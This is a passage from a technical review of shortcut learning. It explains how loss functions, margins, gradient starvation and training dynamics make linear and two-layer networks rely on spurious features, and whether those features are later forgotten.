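where K is the largest margin that the maximum-margin classifier gives to any training example, and c = 2(2K − 1)/B². Both bounds are zero at p = 0.5 and increase with p. The shortcut's share therefore does shrink to zero, but only as fast as 1/ln t, and more slowly when the correlation is stronger. They prove a similar result for logistic loss with two features.

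The model can classify examples correctly even while the shortcut weight decays slowly. In the table, the core weight is larger than the shortcut weight at every time, so the model classifies all conflict examples correctly from the first step. Under the exact dynamics, a model trained with a shortcut of ±10 instead of ±1 misclassifies every conflict example at first, but the core feature outweighs the shortcut by about t = 3.3. Behavioural unlearning is quick in this model, but the shortcut's relative weight takes practically forever to disappear. The leftover weight could still cause errors if the shortcut were stronger in the test data than in training.

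Nagarajan and colleagues also tested whether slow decay matters in nonlinear networks. They made one copy of each image with the shortcut agreeing with the label and one with it disagreeing. They then built a second dataset by duplicating the agreeing images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates do not change the maximum-margin classifier, because it depends only on which distinct examples are present. But a fully connected network on MNIST and a ResNet on CIFAR-10 both relied more on the shortcut when trained on the second dataset. The difference must come from the course of training, since both datasets contain the same distinct images.

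### When the best margin uses the shortcut

The maximum-margin classifier often uses the shortcut, and then no amount of training removes it. Nagarajan and colleagues trace one cause to the number of training examples. When they fitted maximum-margin classifiers to MNIST digits, using random nonlinear features of the images, the length of the weight vector grew with the number of training images. They guess that larger samples contain more unusual digits, which are harder to classify with a good margin.

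Suppose colour matches the label for 9,000 images and conflicts with it for 1,000. A classifier that ignores colour has to separate all 10,000 by shape. An alternative is to let colour provide much of the margin for the 9,000 and use shape mainly for the other 1,000, which requires a shorter weight vector. If r is the length of the shape-only weight vector needed for the minority divided by the length needed for all images, then the shortcut weight satisfies, roughly,

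1 − 2√r ≤ shortcut weight ≤ 1/r − 1

for a shortcut of ±1. When the minority is as hard to classify as the whole dataset, r is 1 and the shortcut weight is zero. When the minority is very easy by comparison, r is close to 0 and the shortcut weight is at least close to 1. Reversing the colour then lowers a margin of 1 by about 2, which makes the answer wrong. For r above 0.25, the lower bound is negative and gives no information. In the MNIST experiment, accuracy with reversed colours fell steadily as p increased from 0.5 to 1.

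A positive shortcut weight alone does not determine the model's predictions. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) therefore looked for conditions under which the shortcut outweighs the core feature in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. In their data, the core feature again equals the label. The shortcut is B times +1 or −1, and all remaining inputs are random noise unrelated to the label.

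A linear model trained with logistic loss on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs each (B = 10, p = 0.9) classified all the training examples correctly. On new examples, it was right for about 90% of the majority group but only about 30% of the minority group. With the correlation reversed in the test data, overall accuracy was still below 40% after 50,000 passes through the training set. The core feature alone would have given 100% accuracy on every group.

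The model had memorised the minority. In high dimensions, the noise in one example is almost perpendicular to the noise in any other, so a model can raise its output on a particular example by adding some of that example's noise to its weights, which barely affects its output on the rest. It can then use the shortcut to fit the majority and memorised noise to fit the minority, where the shortcut fails.

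A simplified calculation shows when this strategy wins. Suppose the noise in different examples is exactly perpendicular, let k be the number of minority examples, and let s be the shortcut's contribution to the margin of a majority example. The core feature then has to contribute 1 − s to bring that margin to 1. Minority examples get 1 − s from the core feature and lose s through the shortcut, so memorised noise has to supply the missing 2s. The squared length of the weight vector is

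(1 − s)² + s²/B² + 4s²k/d

which is smallest at s = 1/(1 + 1/B² + 4k/d). With B = 10, d = 300 and only 10 minority examples, s is about 0.87 and the core feature contributes just 0.13. Such a model would be wrong on nearly every new conflict example. As the number of minority examples grows relative to the number of dimensions, memorising becomes more expensive and s approaches zero.

Puli and colleagues prove a theorem of similar form. With high probability, the maximum-margin classifier relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature if the training set is large enough, the minority makes up less than a tenth of it, d is at least C₁·k·ln(3n), and B is larger than C₂·√(d/k). Here n is the number of training examples, and C₁ and C₂ are unspecified constants. Under these conditions, conflict accuracy is at most 50%. Since d can be smaller than n, the problem can also occur in models with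 fewer weights than examples.

But the theorem may not cover their own experiment. With about 100 minority examples, k·ln(3n) is about 800, so 300 dimensions are enough only if C₁ is below about 0.37. For this case, the simplified calculation gives s = 0.43 and a core feature contribution of 0.57, which would put conflict accuracy slightly above one half. This is only a rough guide, because the noise in 1,000 examples cannot all be perpendicular in 300 dimensions. Still, it suggests that slow convergence, not the maximum-margin classifier itself, caused part of the reliance measured after 50,000 passes. The outcome is also sensitive to the setup. In a related experiment with 200 inputs instead of 300, the model kept some weight on the shortcut but reached 100% test accuracy.

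### Losses that keep margins equal

If maximizing the margin causes the bias, a different loss should help. A model that uses the shortcut tends to have larger margins on majority examples than on minority ones. Puli and colleagues prove that, in their data with fewer input dimensions than examples, the only linear model with the same margin on every training example is the one that uses the core feature alone.

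They therefore tried losses that fall until the margin reaches a chosen size and rise beyond it. One adds a penalty on the squared output to logistic loss. With these losses, the linear model reached 100% accuracy on the reversed test data within 5,000 passes. Likewise, a two-layer network stayed below 40% after 40,000 passes with ordinary logistic loss but reached 100% with the modified losses.

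Squared loss also has its minimum at a fixed margin, so a linear model trained with it on these data would unlearn the shortcut. When the model has fewer inputs than examples, the loss has a single minimum, with a weight of 1 on the core feature and 0 on everything else, and gradient descent converges to it exponentially fast.

The gains on real data were smaller. With the squared-output penalty, worst-group accuracy rose from 70.8% to 80.5% on Waterbirds, from 72.8% to 81.4% on CelebA, and from 60.1% to 69.9% on CivilComments, where models classify online comments as toxic or not. These are averages over only two runs, and the researchers chose the settings using group labels on validation data. When they chose settings without those labels, the penalty still raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 57.5% to 70.3%. Large pretrained networks have far more weights than training examples,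 so many solutions have equal margins and the uniqueness theorem does not apply to these networks. That may be one reason the shortcut did not disappear completely.

### Why the results differ

The main linear examples compare as follows at p = 0.9.

| | Jain and colleagues | Nagarajan and colleagues, two features | Puli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Squared | Exponential | Logistic |
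| Training data | New examples throughout | No noise to memorise | 1,000 examples with 298 noise inputs |
| Core feature | Sign of a continuous quantity | Exactly +1 or −1 | Exactly +1 or −1 |
| Shortcut relative to core | Falls to a fixed level | Falls as 1/ln t | Still larger after 50,000 passes |
| Conflict accuracy after long training | About 14% | 100% | About 30% |

The study that describes the shortcut as transient has the lowest conflict accuracy, and the one that stresses how slowly it fades has the highest. Labels such as "transient" and "persistent" are therefore of little use without the measure they are based on.

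Which loss removes the shortcut better depends on the core feature. If that feature is a clean +1 or −1 and examples are plentiful, squared loss removes the shortcut quickly and completely, whereas logistic loss leaves a trace of it for a very long time. In Jain and colleagues' data, logistic loss would do better. The true rule classifies every example correctly, so logistic loss can approach zero, but only if the weight vector lines up with that rule. Conflict accuracy would then approach 100%, while squared loss leaves it at about 14%.

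Whether a model can memorise depends on sample size and dimension, and online training rules memorising out. With a fixed number of inputs and a fixed p, a larger training set contains more minority examples, and their theorem eventually stops applying. When there are more inputs than examples, squared loss offers no guarantee either. Many weight vectors then fit the training data perfectly, and gradient descent from zero finds the shortest, which can again combine the shortcut with memorised noise. Hermann and colleagues found that linear models are nearly unbiased in the favourable case, with squared loss and 32 times as many examples as inputs.

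### How long a network behaves like a linear model

Results about linear models also matter for nonlinear networks, because a nonlinear network can behave almost exactly like a linear model early in training. *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves this for two-layer networks trained by gradient descent on squared loss.

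Their main theorem covers training of the first layer only. It compares the network with a linear model that receives the same inputs and a constant, starts at zero and uses the same learning rate. If the numbers of training examples and hidden neurons are both somewhat larger than the input dimension d, the average squared difference between the two models' outputs is small, and it shrinks as d grows. This holds at every step up to

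T = c·d·ln(d)/η

where c is a constant and η is the learning rate. The two models also agree on new inputs from the same distribution. The theorem places no condition on the labels except that they lie between −1 and +1. When the second layer learns too, the comparison model needs one more input, the length of the input vector. Hu and colleagues also present experiments in which deeper and convolutional networks behave similarly.

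The proof shows that the neural tangent kernel at initialisation is close to the kernel of the linear model. Unlike the usual kernel theory, the proof does not require an extremely wide network, and the network can develop new features after time T.

This early phase can last long enough for the linear model to get close to its best fit, which it does by time T if the inputs vary to a reasonable degree in every direction. The network follows the linear model throughout, quickly learning the shortcut and more slowly learning whatever else a weighted sum can capture. Jain and colleagues' two clusters meet the conditions on the inputs if they are equally large and the inputs are suitably rescaled. A two-layer network trained on them would therefore pass through a stage where its answers resemble those of the best linear fit, including its errors on conflict examples at p = 0.9. SPARE, a method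 for finding minority examples early in training, builds on this approximation.

The theorem assumes that the inputs have mean zero and are a linear transformation of independent components. A shortcut that correlates with an XOR rule violates this independence, so the theorem does not strictly cover that case. If the approximation still held, the network could at first use only the shortcut, because no weighted sum of the inputs can capture XOR.

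## How does an early shortcut hold back the core feature in a nonlinear network?

If a linear model can use the core feature, it only has to adjust its weights to do so. A network with hidden layers may first have to construct the core feature from several inputs, and a shortcut it has already learned can make this much slower. Qiu and colleagues built a dataset to measure the delay. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, Tyler LaBonte and Vidya Muthukumar then worked out mathematically how this delay arises for an XOR rule. Both studies mainly concern behavioural unlearning, meaning whether and when the network starts to classify minority examples correctly.

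### Two rules in one string of bits

Each input in Qiu and colleagues' data is a string of n bits, each +1 or −1. The core feature is a rule applied to c of the bits that always gives the label. The shortcut is a rule applied to s other bits that agrees with the label at rate p. The remaining bits are noise. To generate an example, the researchers choose whether the two rules will agree (with probability p) or disagree, then pick at random from the strings that fit that choice.

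With this design they can vary how complex each rule is, because both come from the same family. They use two families:

- A **parity** is the product of its bits. Someone who knows all the bits but one still knows nothing about the product, so a partial solution is worthless. The time a network needs to learn a parity grows exponentially with the number of bits, which is called the degree.
- A **staircase** is the sign of x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and so on. The first bit alone already predicts the answer to some extent, and each term that the network learns helps it to find the next. Learning time grows only polynomially with the degree.

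Qiu and colleagues consider staircases more representative of real data, where networks also tend to improve gradually.

### Why the simpler rule has the larger gradient

Take a single hidden ReLU neuron whose initial weights are all +1. It is active when most of its inputs are +1, so it takes a majority vote over the n bits. Because the network as a whole outputs 0 for every input at the start, the first update to the neuron's weight on bit j is proportional to the average of

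label × bit j × (1 if the neuron is active, 0 if not)

If bit j belongs to a four-bit shortcut parity, the label correlates with the product of all four bits, so label × bit j correlates with the product of the other three. The size of the update therefore depends on how strongly a majority vote over all n bits correlates with the product of those three. For a bit in a ten-bit core parity, the size depends on the vote's correlation with a product of nine bits, which is much weaker.

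For large n, the shortcut's initial gradient (measured relative to that of the noise bits) exceeds the core feature's by a factor of the order of

(2p − 1) · n^((c − s)/2)

The gap is smaller for short strings. With 21 bits, a four-bit shortcut, a ten-bit core parity and p = 0.9, Qiu and colleagues' expressions give a gap of about a factor of 16.

After this head start, a network learning parities goes through a stage where its output approaches that of the best classifier that uses only the shortcut.

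### What a fitted shortcut does to the core gradient

Under logistic loss, an example affects the weights in proportion to the probability the model assigns to the wrong label. An untrained network assigns each label a probability of ½. A network that has fitted the shortcut assigns the wrong label a probability of 1 − p on majority examples and p on minority examples. At p = 0.9, the contributions are as follows.

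| | Share of data | Weight per example at the start | Total at the start | Weight per example with the shortcut fitted | Total with the shortcut fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Minority | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Both | 1 | | 0.50 | | 0.18 |

The total has dropped from ½ to 2p(1 − p). Relative to training without a shortcut correlation, fitting the shortcut therefore multiplies the core gradient by

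2p(1 − p) / ½ = 4p(1 − p)

which is 0.36 at p = 0.9 and 0.04 at p = 0.99.

The two groups now contribute equally to the gradient. Their contributions cancel for the shortcut, which is why it has stopped growing, but add up for the core feature, as they would in balanced data. The fitted shortcut therefore makes the core gradient smaller without changing its direction, so the network should still learn the core feature if training continues long enough.

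This also explains why simpler shortcuts hold back the core feature more. The network fits them sooner, so the gradient for the core feature is reduced for more of training.

The derivation assumes that one part of the network has fitted the shortcut perfectly and the rest still outputs almost nothing, so it describes only the beginning of core learning. Qiu and colleagues also give a formula for later stages, which implies that the factor rises towards 2√(p(1 − p)) as the network becomes confident in the core feature. This limit is 0.6 at p = 0.9 and 0.2 at p = 0.99, so the shortcut still holds back the core feature later in training, but less than at the start.

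A shortcut can also use up neurons. Suppose a neuron's weights on the shortcut bits are so large that the core bits never affect whether it is active. If the core feature is a parity, the update to the neuron's weight on a core bit then depends on the average product of the other core bits, which is zero, so the neuron receives no gradient towards the core feature. Qiu and colleagues point out that a small network might have too few neurons left to learn the core feature.

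### The delay in experiments

Qiu and colleagues trained two-layer networks with 100 hidden neurons on fresh examples. They measured how long a network took to reach a correlation of 0.95 with the core feature on balanced data (97.5% accuracy). Simple shortcuts caused the longest delays, but even a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature slowed learning.

The agreement rate p had little effect on training time up to about 0.8, but above that, training time increased sharply. Even at p = 0.99, the network eventually fitted the core function perfectly.

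Qiu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the threshold. One is that the shortcut's initial gradient exceeds the core feature's only when p is high enough. This seems unlikely to explain a threshold near 0.8, because in the example with 21 bits the shortcut's gradient is already larger at p = 0.53. The other is that a strong correlation makes it harder for gradient descent to undo what the shortcut neurons have learned. The slowdown factor alone may explain the apparent threshold. If training time grows as 1/(4p(1 − p)), it increases by a factor of 1.2 at p = 0.7, 1.6 at 0.8, 2.8 at 0.9 and 25 at 0.99. This increase is smooth, but it would look like a threshold in a bar chart.

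With a fixed dataset, the delay can turn into a lasting failure. When Qiu and colleagues trained on 20,000 parity examples, many runs ended with a low core correlation, and the outcome depended heavily on the random initial weights. In a harder staircase task with 60,000 examples and p = 0.9, the final core correlation was 0.56, compared with 0.76 when the shortcut was uninformative. Memorisation is a likely cause, because minority examples supply half of the remaining core gradient only until the network memorises them.

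With staircases, unlike parities, the network starts by learning the low-degree terms of both the core feature and the shortcut at the same time, so it may never rely on the shortcut alone. This is a problem for methods that use a network's early mistakes to identify the minority group.

The optimiser also affects how much of the core feature a network learns. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares SGD with Adam, which scales the step for each weight by the recent size of its gradients. Both were used to train a three-layer network on data with a core staircase of degree 8 and a single-bit shortcut, with p = 0.9. The SGD network relied heavily on the shortcut, while the Adam network learned more of the core feature and was more accurate on test data. This would be expected if small gradients cause the delay, since Adam partly compensates for them, but the comparison does not isolate that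 cause.

### A full proof for XOR

Qiu and colleagues analyse separate stages of training and make assumptions about how each begins, whereas LaBonte and Muthukumar follow a network from its random initial weights. Their inputs have d bits. The label is +1 if the first two bits differ and −1 if they match, so the core feature is XOR. The third bit is the shortcut, and the rest are noise. Both layers of a two-layer ReLU network train at once, on large, fresh batches with logistic loss.

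Each hidden neuron has d input weights and an output weight, whose sign determines whether the neuron's activity counts towards +1 or −1. The neuron's shortcut weight is its input weight on the third bit. Its core weight measures how well its input weights on the first two bits suit XOR. For example, if the output weight is positive, those two input weights should have opposite signs so that the neuron responds when the bits differ.

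LaBonte and Muthukumar divide training into three phases. In the durations below, η is the learning rate, and constant factors are left out.

**Phase Ia** lasts √(log d / d)/η steps. At the start, the shortcut weight has the wrong sign in about half of the neurons. For example, a neuron might raise the output towards +1 but respond more when the third bit is −1. The gradient pushes each shortcut weight towards the sign of the neuron's output weight. The phase is short because the initial shortcut weight is only about 1/√d of the neuron's total weight.

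**Phase Ib** lasts log(log d)/η steps. Shortcut weights grow exponentially. Core weights can grow at a similar exponential rate, but their initial push is smaller by a factor of about √d, ignoring logarithms. This is because a neuron learns about XOR only from inputs where the first two bits decide whether it is active, and such inputs are rare when there are so many other bits. By the end of this phase, the network's prediction matches the third bit on almost every input. So far, the shortcut has grown faster than the core feature but has not suppressed it.

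**Phase II** takes up most of the training time, (log d / log(log d) + log(1/θ))/η steps, where θ is the size of the initial weights. Margins are now close to +γ for majority examples and −γ for minority examples, and γ increases with the shortcut weights. In each step, a shortcut weight grows by approximately

η × shortcut weight × (p − 1/(1 + e^(−γ)))

The growth slows as γ increases. The limit on how fast core weights can grow also shrinks, roughly in proportion to e^(−γ), so a stronger shortcut suppresses the core feature more.

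According to the theorem, at the end of Phase II, with high probability, the network classifies almost all majority examples correctly and almost all minority examples incorrectly. The exceptions make up at most d^(−C) of each group, for a constant C. The result requires the minority share, 1 − p, to shrink faster than 1/log d as the number of bits grows, because otherwise the shortcut might stop growing before the phase ends.

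By then, the network has seen plenty of data. Margalit Glasgow had shown earlier that SGD can learn XOR from a comparable number of examples when there is no shortcut. The failure also doesn't require a shortage of minority examples. If the minority share is 1/(log d)², for instance, the theorem's batches are large enough to contain very many of them.

But the theorem covers only a limited training time, so it does not prove that the network would never learn XOR. It also requires very small initial weights, which LaBonte and Muthukumar think slow XOR learning further, so the shortcut may not be responsible for the entire delay. The condition on the minority share concerns what happens as d grows, so we can't use it to determine whether the theorem covers a particular dataset, such as one with 100 bits and a 5% minority.

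### When the minority share stays fixed

With a fixed minority share, the shortcut's growth rate reaches zero at γ = ln(p/(1 − p)) and is negative for larger γ. LaBonte and Muthukumar therefore expect γ to overshoot this value, after which the shortcut weights would shrink. This would weaken the suppression and let the network learn XOR.

In their simulations of networks with ten neurons and 100 input bits, shortcut weights did grow exponentially and then shrink, and several neurons learned XOR at around step 500 if the minority share was large enough. In runs with 50 neurons and a large enough minority, the network eventually classified both groups perfectly, though it kept some weight on the shortcut.

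Overshooting may not be the main cause of the reversal, however. LaBonte and Muthukumar also analyse a simplified model in which the shortcut weight rises towards its equilibrium but never passes it as long as the core weight is zero. In this model, the shortcut weight falls only when the core weight grows, so learning the core feature causes the shortcut to shrink rather than the other way round. At equilibrium, the majority's pull on the shortcut weight exactly balances the minority's. A growing core weight raises every example's margin by the same amount, which weakens each example's pull equally. The majority has more examples, so it loses more pull in total and the shortcut weight declines.

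The model has a single representative neuron with shortcut weight S and core weight K, and its output weight also has size S. The margins are

majority margin = S(K + S)

minority margin = S(K − S)

so the network starts to classify minority examples correctly when K overtakes S. The shortcut's equilibrium is S = √(ln(p/(1 − p))). If the core weight starts at a small value K₀ while S is at equilibrium, it grows exponentially at rate

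R = 2p(1 − p) · ln(p/(1 − p))

and overtakes the shortcut after

crossing time = ln(S/K₀) / R

where one unit of time is 1/η steps. For p = 0.9 and K₀ = 0.01, S is 1.48 and R is 0.396, which gives a crossing time of about 12.6. For p = 0.99, S is 2.14 and R is only 0.091, and the crossing time is about 59. At a learning rate of 0.05, these are roughly 250 and 1,180 steps.

The first part of R, 2p(1 − p), is the reduced total from Qiu and colleagues' derivation. It falls by a factor of nine as p rises from 0.9 to 0.99, but the crossing time increases less than fivefold because a stronger correlation also leads to a larger output weight, which amplifies the core gradient.

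| Agreement rate p | Core gradient factor, 4p(1 − p) | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.96 | 21.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 10.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 12.6 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 59 |
| 0.999 | 0.004 | 404 |

The value for p = 0.6 shows a weakness of the model, because it implies that a nearly useless shortcut delays the core feature more than a shortcut that is right 90% of the time. At p = 0.5, the core weight would not grow at all. This happens because the model ties the neuron's output weight to its shortcut weight, so a neuron without a shortcut could not learn anything. Real networks don't have this restriction. The formula is more plausible for strong correlations, where it gives a long but finite delay for any p below 1.

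The crossing time also does not account for the time the shortcut needs to reach equilibrium or for the effect of the growing core weight on the margins. LaBonte and Muthukumar argue that this effect changes the result by only a bounded amount, however small K₀ is.

No one has yet proved that XOR eventually dominates the shortcut in a full network with a fixed minority share. The Phase II argument relies on margins clustering around +γ and −γ, but in the simulations they don't cluster this way when the minority is large. LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest studying infinitely wide networks instead, where one could track the distribution of neurons. Their theorem also covers only two-layer networks with binary inputs, one shortcut and one core feature.

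### Gradient starvation

Examples that a network already classifies confidently contribute little gradient, so they do little to teach it a second feature. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect gradient starvation. They considered a class in which every example contains one feature and a share q also contain another. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so both are perfectly reliable. They proved, under strong assumptions about the data and the initial weights, that if training stops once the network gives every example in the class a probability of at least 1 − δ, its probability for an input with only the rarer feature is at most

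1 / (1 + (δ/(1 − δ))^q)

With q = 0.1 and a required confidence of 99.99%, this limit is just 72%.

They also brightened all the dogs and darkened all the cats in a set of photographs. A network trained on these images classified similarly altered test images perfectly but got only 43.2% of unaltered ones right. Brightness was enough to separate the training images, so the network didn't need to learn any other difference between cats and dogs.

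Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) formally defined the effect in *Gradient Starvation*. One feature starves another if strengthening it reduces the trained network's response to the other. They proved that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength in a network with a fixed neural tangent kernel, trained with logistic loss and a small penalty on large weights. Starvation can therefore occur without the network developing new features. Under squared loss, the patterns of a fixed kernel evolve independently, but logistic loss couples them because each example's gradient depends on its total margin.

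Starvation is only part of what produces the 4p(1 − p) slowdown. In the table for p = 0.9, fitting the shortcut cuts the majority's contribution from 0.45 to 0.09, which is starvation. But it also raises the minority's contribution from 0.05 to 0.09, because the network is now confidently wrong on those examples. At p = 1, as in the altered cat and dog photographs, there is no minority, and the core gradient keeps shrinking as the network becomes more confident. The XOR theorem is close to this case because its minority is too small to make up for the majority's lost gradient in the time available.

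In an experiment by Pezeshki and colleagues, a small shift in the training data changed which features a network used. They trained a two-layer network on two classes of points in a plane. When a vertical line could barely separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal position and placed its boundary very close to some of the points. When they shifted the points slightly so that no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. In the separable case, neither longer training nor a switch to Adam produced the curved boundary.

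If overconfidence causes starvation, penalising large outputs should help. Pezeshki and colleagues tested a penalty on the squared output, which they call spectral decoupling, on the noisy coloured digits from *Invariant Risk Minimization*. Accuracy with reversed colours rose from 23.7% to 68.4%, while a classifier using only the digit could reach at most 75%. However, they chose the settings using the reversed test data. Colour is also the better predictor in that training set, so a network may rely on it without any starvation. They also tested a variant of the penalty, with four settings to tune, on recognising blond hair in CelebA, where only 0.85% of the training images showed blond men. It raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%.

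The network still learned colour despite the penalty. On coloured images with no digit, the networks trained with and without the penalty both scored 9.4% when the colours were reversed, so both were relying on colour. The network trained with the penalty was much less confident in these answers, which allowed the digit's shape to outweigh colour when both were present.

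## Once the core feature is learned, is the shortcut forgotten?

The networks that Qiu and colleagues trained on fresh examples eventually fitted the core feature perfectly, even at p = 0.99, and their outputs no longer followed the shortcut. But when the correlation was strong, the shortcut usually remained in the same neurons that had learned it at the start.

### Two groups of neurons

Late in training, Qiu and colleagues sorted the hidden neurons of their two-layer networks into core neurons, with larger weights on the core bits, and shortcut neurons, with larger weights on the shortcut bits. The shortcut neurons had acquired their weights in the early phase, and almost all of them kept larger weights on the shortcut bits. The core neurons had missed this early growth and built up weight on the core bits gradually.

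The network therefore learned the core feature with other neurons, and the shortcut neurons changed little. This fits the earlier result that a neuron dominated by shortcut bits may receive no gradient towards a core parity.

A four-layer network trained on staircases also split into core and shortcut neurons. Core neurons received input mainly from core neurons in the layer below, and shortcut neurons mainly from shortcut neurons. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR simulations, neurons with large core weights also had small shortcut weights, and vice versa.

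### How much of the shortcut remains

Qiu and colleagues used probes to measure how decodable the shortcut was throughout training. In their main parity experiment, the shortcut was a product of four bits. This is much harder to decode from 100 random neurons than a colour is, so high decodability must come mostly from training.

At high p, the shortcut remained decodable long after the network had learned the core feature. The weights of the shortcut neurons also stayed large in both layers, even with added regularisation, so these neurons were still connected to the output. In one comparison, the average last-layer weight on the parity task was 0.97 for shortcut neurons and 1.53 for core neurons, and on the staircase task it was 0.77 and 1.38.

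When p was about 0.6, by contrast, both the decodability of the shortcut and the total weight of the shortcut neurons fell as the network learned the core feature. This is at least partly representational forgetting, and it happened without any change in the training data. So whether a network forgets a shortcut seems to depend on how well the shortcut predicts the label.

### The same checks on images

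In image networks, Qiu and colleagues had to identify core and shortcut neurons indirectly. They froze a trained network and refitted its last layer twice, once to predict the core feature and once to predict the shortcut. They counted neurons with a weight above a threshold in the first refit as core neurons, and those above it in the second as shortcut neurons.

On Waterbirds, there were 135 core neurons and 72 shortcut neurons, with only 6 in both groups. Domino images join two pictures into one, in this case a photograph of a truck or a car, which is the core feature, and a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the shortcut. On these images, there were 86 core neurons and 81 shortcut neurons, with 5 in both groups. The result on CelebA was similar, with 149 core neurons, 134 shortcut neurons and 12 in both groups.

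These small overlaps are weaker evidence of separation than they appear, because they are no smaller than would be expected by chance. The Waterbirds and Domino networks were ResNet-50s, whose final representation has 2,048 neurons. Random sets of 135 and 72 of these neurons would share about 5, and sets of 86 and 81 would share about 3.

The researchers also removed the shared neurons and measured how well the remaining ones predicted each feature, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On Waterbirds, the score fell from 0.834 to 0.779 for the bird and from 0.826 to 0.816 for the background. On Domino images, it fell from 0.804 to 0.800 for the vehicle and stayed at 1 for the digit. The shared neurons were not essential for predicting either feature, though removing five or six neurons might do little damage in any network.

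The image results are better evidence that both features remain decodable, but Waterbirds is a difficult case. A ResNet-50 trained on it from random weights does not learn to recognise the birds, so researchers start from a network already trained on a large collection of photographs. That network probably represents backgrounds before it sees any Waterbirds images. Finding the background in its activations afterwards is therefore little evidence of whether an early shortcut persists.

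Qiu and colleagues tracked accuracy and decodability during training on coloured digits but did not sort the neurons. Li and colleagues also trained networks on coloured digits, and they base their theory on the assumption that separate core and shortcut subnetworks form early in training.

Even if the two features use separate neurons, those neurons don't have to be in separate layers. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) examined which layers of image networks encode a shortcut and which are responsible for degrading the core feature. Both processes involved multiple layers, with earlier layers typically contributing more to encoding the shortcut and later layers more to degrading the core feature. Each feature could still have its own group of neurons spread across the whole network, but a researcher can't expect to remove a shortcut by replacing a single layer.

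### Why the shortcut keeps part of the margin

Qiu and colleagues explain the persistence with a simple model. They treat the network as the sum of two parts, one that has learned the core feature and one that has learned the shortcut. The core part contributes c to the margin of every example. The shortcut part adds s for majority examples and subtracts s for minority examples. The margins are therefore c + s and c − s, and the average logistic loss, leaving out a constant factor, is

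loss = −p·ln φ(c + s) − (1 − p)·ln φ(c − s)

where φ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the sigmoid function, which turns a margin into the probability that the model assigns to the correct label.

Suppose the core part has reached a given c. The best shortcut margin is the value of s at which the loss stops falling, which is where

p / (1 + e^(c + s)) = (1 − p) / (1 + e^(c − s))

The left side is the majority's pull towards a larger s, and the right side is the minority's pull towards a smaller one. Solving for s gives

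e^s = [(2p − 1) + √((2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)e^(2c))] / [2(1 − p)e^c]

If the network has not yet learned the core feature, c is 0 and the best s is ln(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of the shortcut being right. If c is very large, the 1 in each denominator hardly matters, and the condition becomes

p·e^(−s) = (1 − p)·e^s

The core margin c drops out because a larger c weakens the pull of both groups by the same factor. The solution is s = ½·ln(p/(1 − p)), so the best shortcut margin falls by half as the network learns the core feature and then levels off.

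| Agreement rate p | Best s at c = 0 | Best s at c = 2 | Best s as c grows | Core margin at which c overtakes s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.28 | 1.10 | 1.42 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.92 | 2.30 | 2.64 |

The last column shows when behavioural unlearning happens. At p = 0.9, the model classifies minority examples correctly once c exceeds s, which is 1.42 at that point. The core feature then outweighs the shortcut, but the shortcut still contributes to every output, and more training can lower s only to 1.10.

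Qiu and colleagues also expect the shortcut to persist, but they attribute this to training stopping too soon. They write that the loss is lowest when c goes to infinity and that s then goes to 0, but that c always stays finite in practice, which leaves s above zero. However, as c goes to infinity, the loss approaches zero for any fixed s, so the lowest possible loss does not require the shortcut to vanish. The best s for each c levels off at half the log-odds as c increases, which implies that the shortcut would remain however long training continued.

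In any case, the force on s soon becomes very small. At p = 0.9 and c = 10, the pull that returns s to its best value after a small disturbance is about 3,300 times weaker than at c = 0.

The shortcut weight in Nagarajan and colleagues' linear model also converges to half the log-odds from below. In a nonlinear network that at first fits only the shortcut, the shortcut margin should overshoot this value and then come down. The result depends on the loss. With squared loss, the best shortcut margin in the same two-part model is (2p − 1)(1 − c), which reaches zero when the core margin c reaches 1.

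The model only partly explains the fading at p = 0.6. It predicts that the shortcut margin will halve at every agreement rate, so a weak correlation leaves a smaller margin (0.20 compared with 1.10) but does not cause a larger proportional drop. When the shortcut provides so little benefit, other updates may gradually overwrite its neurons, but the model does not include that step. It also describes only the shortcut's effect on the output, not its decodability.

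### Shortcut neurons that do not last

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, dispute the assumption that the shortcut part of the network is stable. They trained a ResNet-18 on coloured digits with p = 0.975, using either a high (0.1) or a low (0.001) learning rate. At several points in training, they classified each neuron in the last convolutional layer by whether it responded more selectively to the digit or to the colour, then checked how many were still in the same group at the end.

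At the high learning rate, nearly all neurons that favoured the digit after about ten steps still favoured it at the end of training. Neurons that favoured colour were much less stable. In a fully connected network, the researchers saw individual neurons use colour more and more until a single large update reduced that use. They suspect that confident mistakes on minority examples caused such updates.

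In Qiu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, shortcut neurons kept their role from early in training. The learning rate is a plausible reason for the difference, since Qiu and colleagues used 0.0001 for their bit strings, but the two studies also differ in architecture and data. The results also conflict less directly than they seem to, because Barsbey and colleagues recorded which feature dominates a neuron, and a neuron that has come to favour the digit may still carry some information about colour. Their experiment therefore shows that shortcut neurons can change roles, but not that the network has forgotten the shortcut.

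### How much room early features take up

Probe accuracy may not distinguish a feature that is barely present from one that dominates the activations. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) distinguished these cases in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* by predicting the activations from the feature, instead of the reverse, and calculating what share of the variation in activations across inputs the feature explained.

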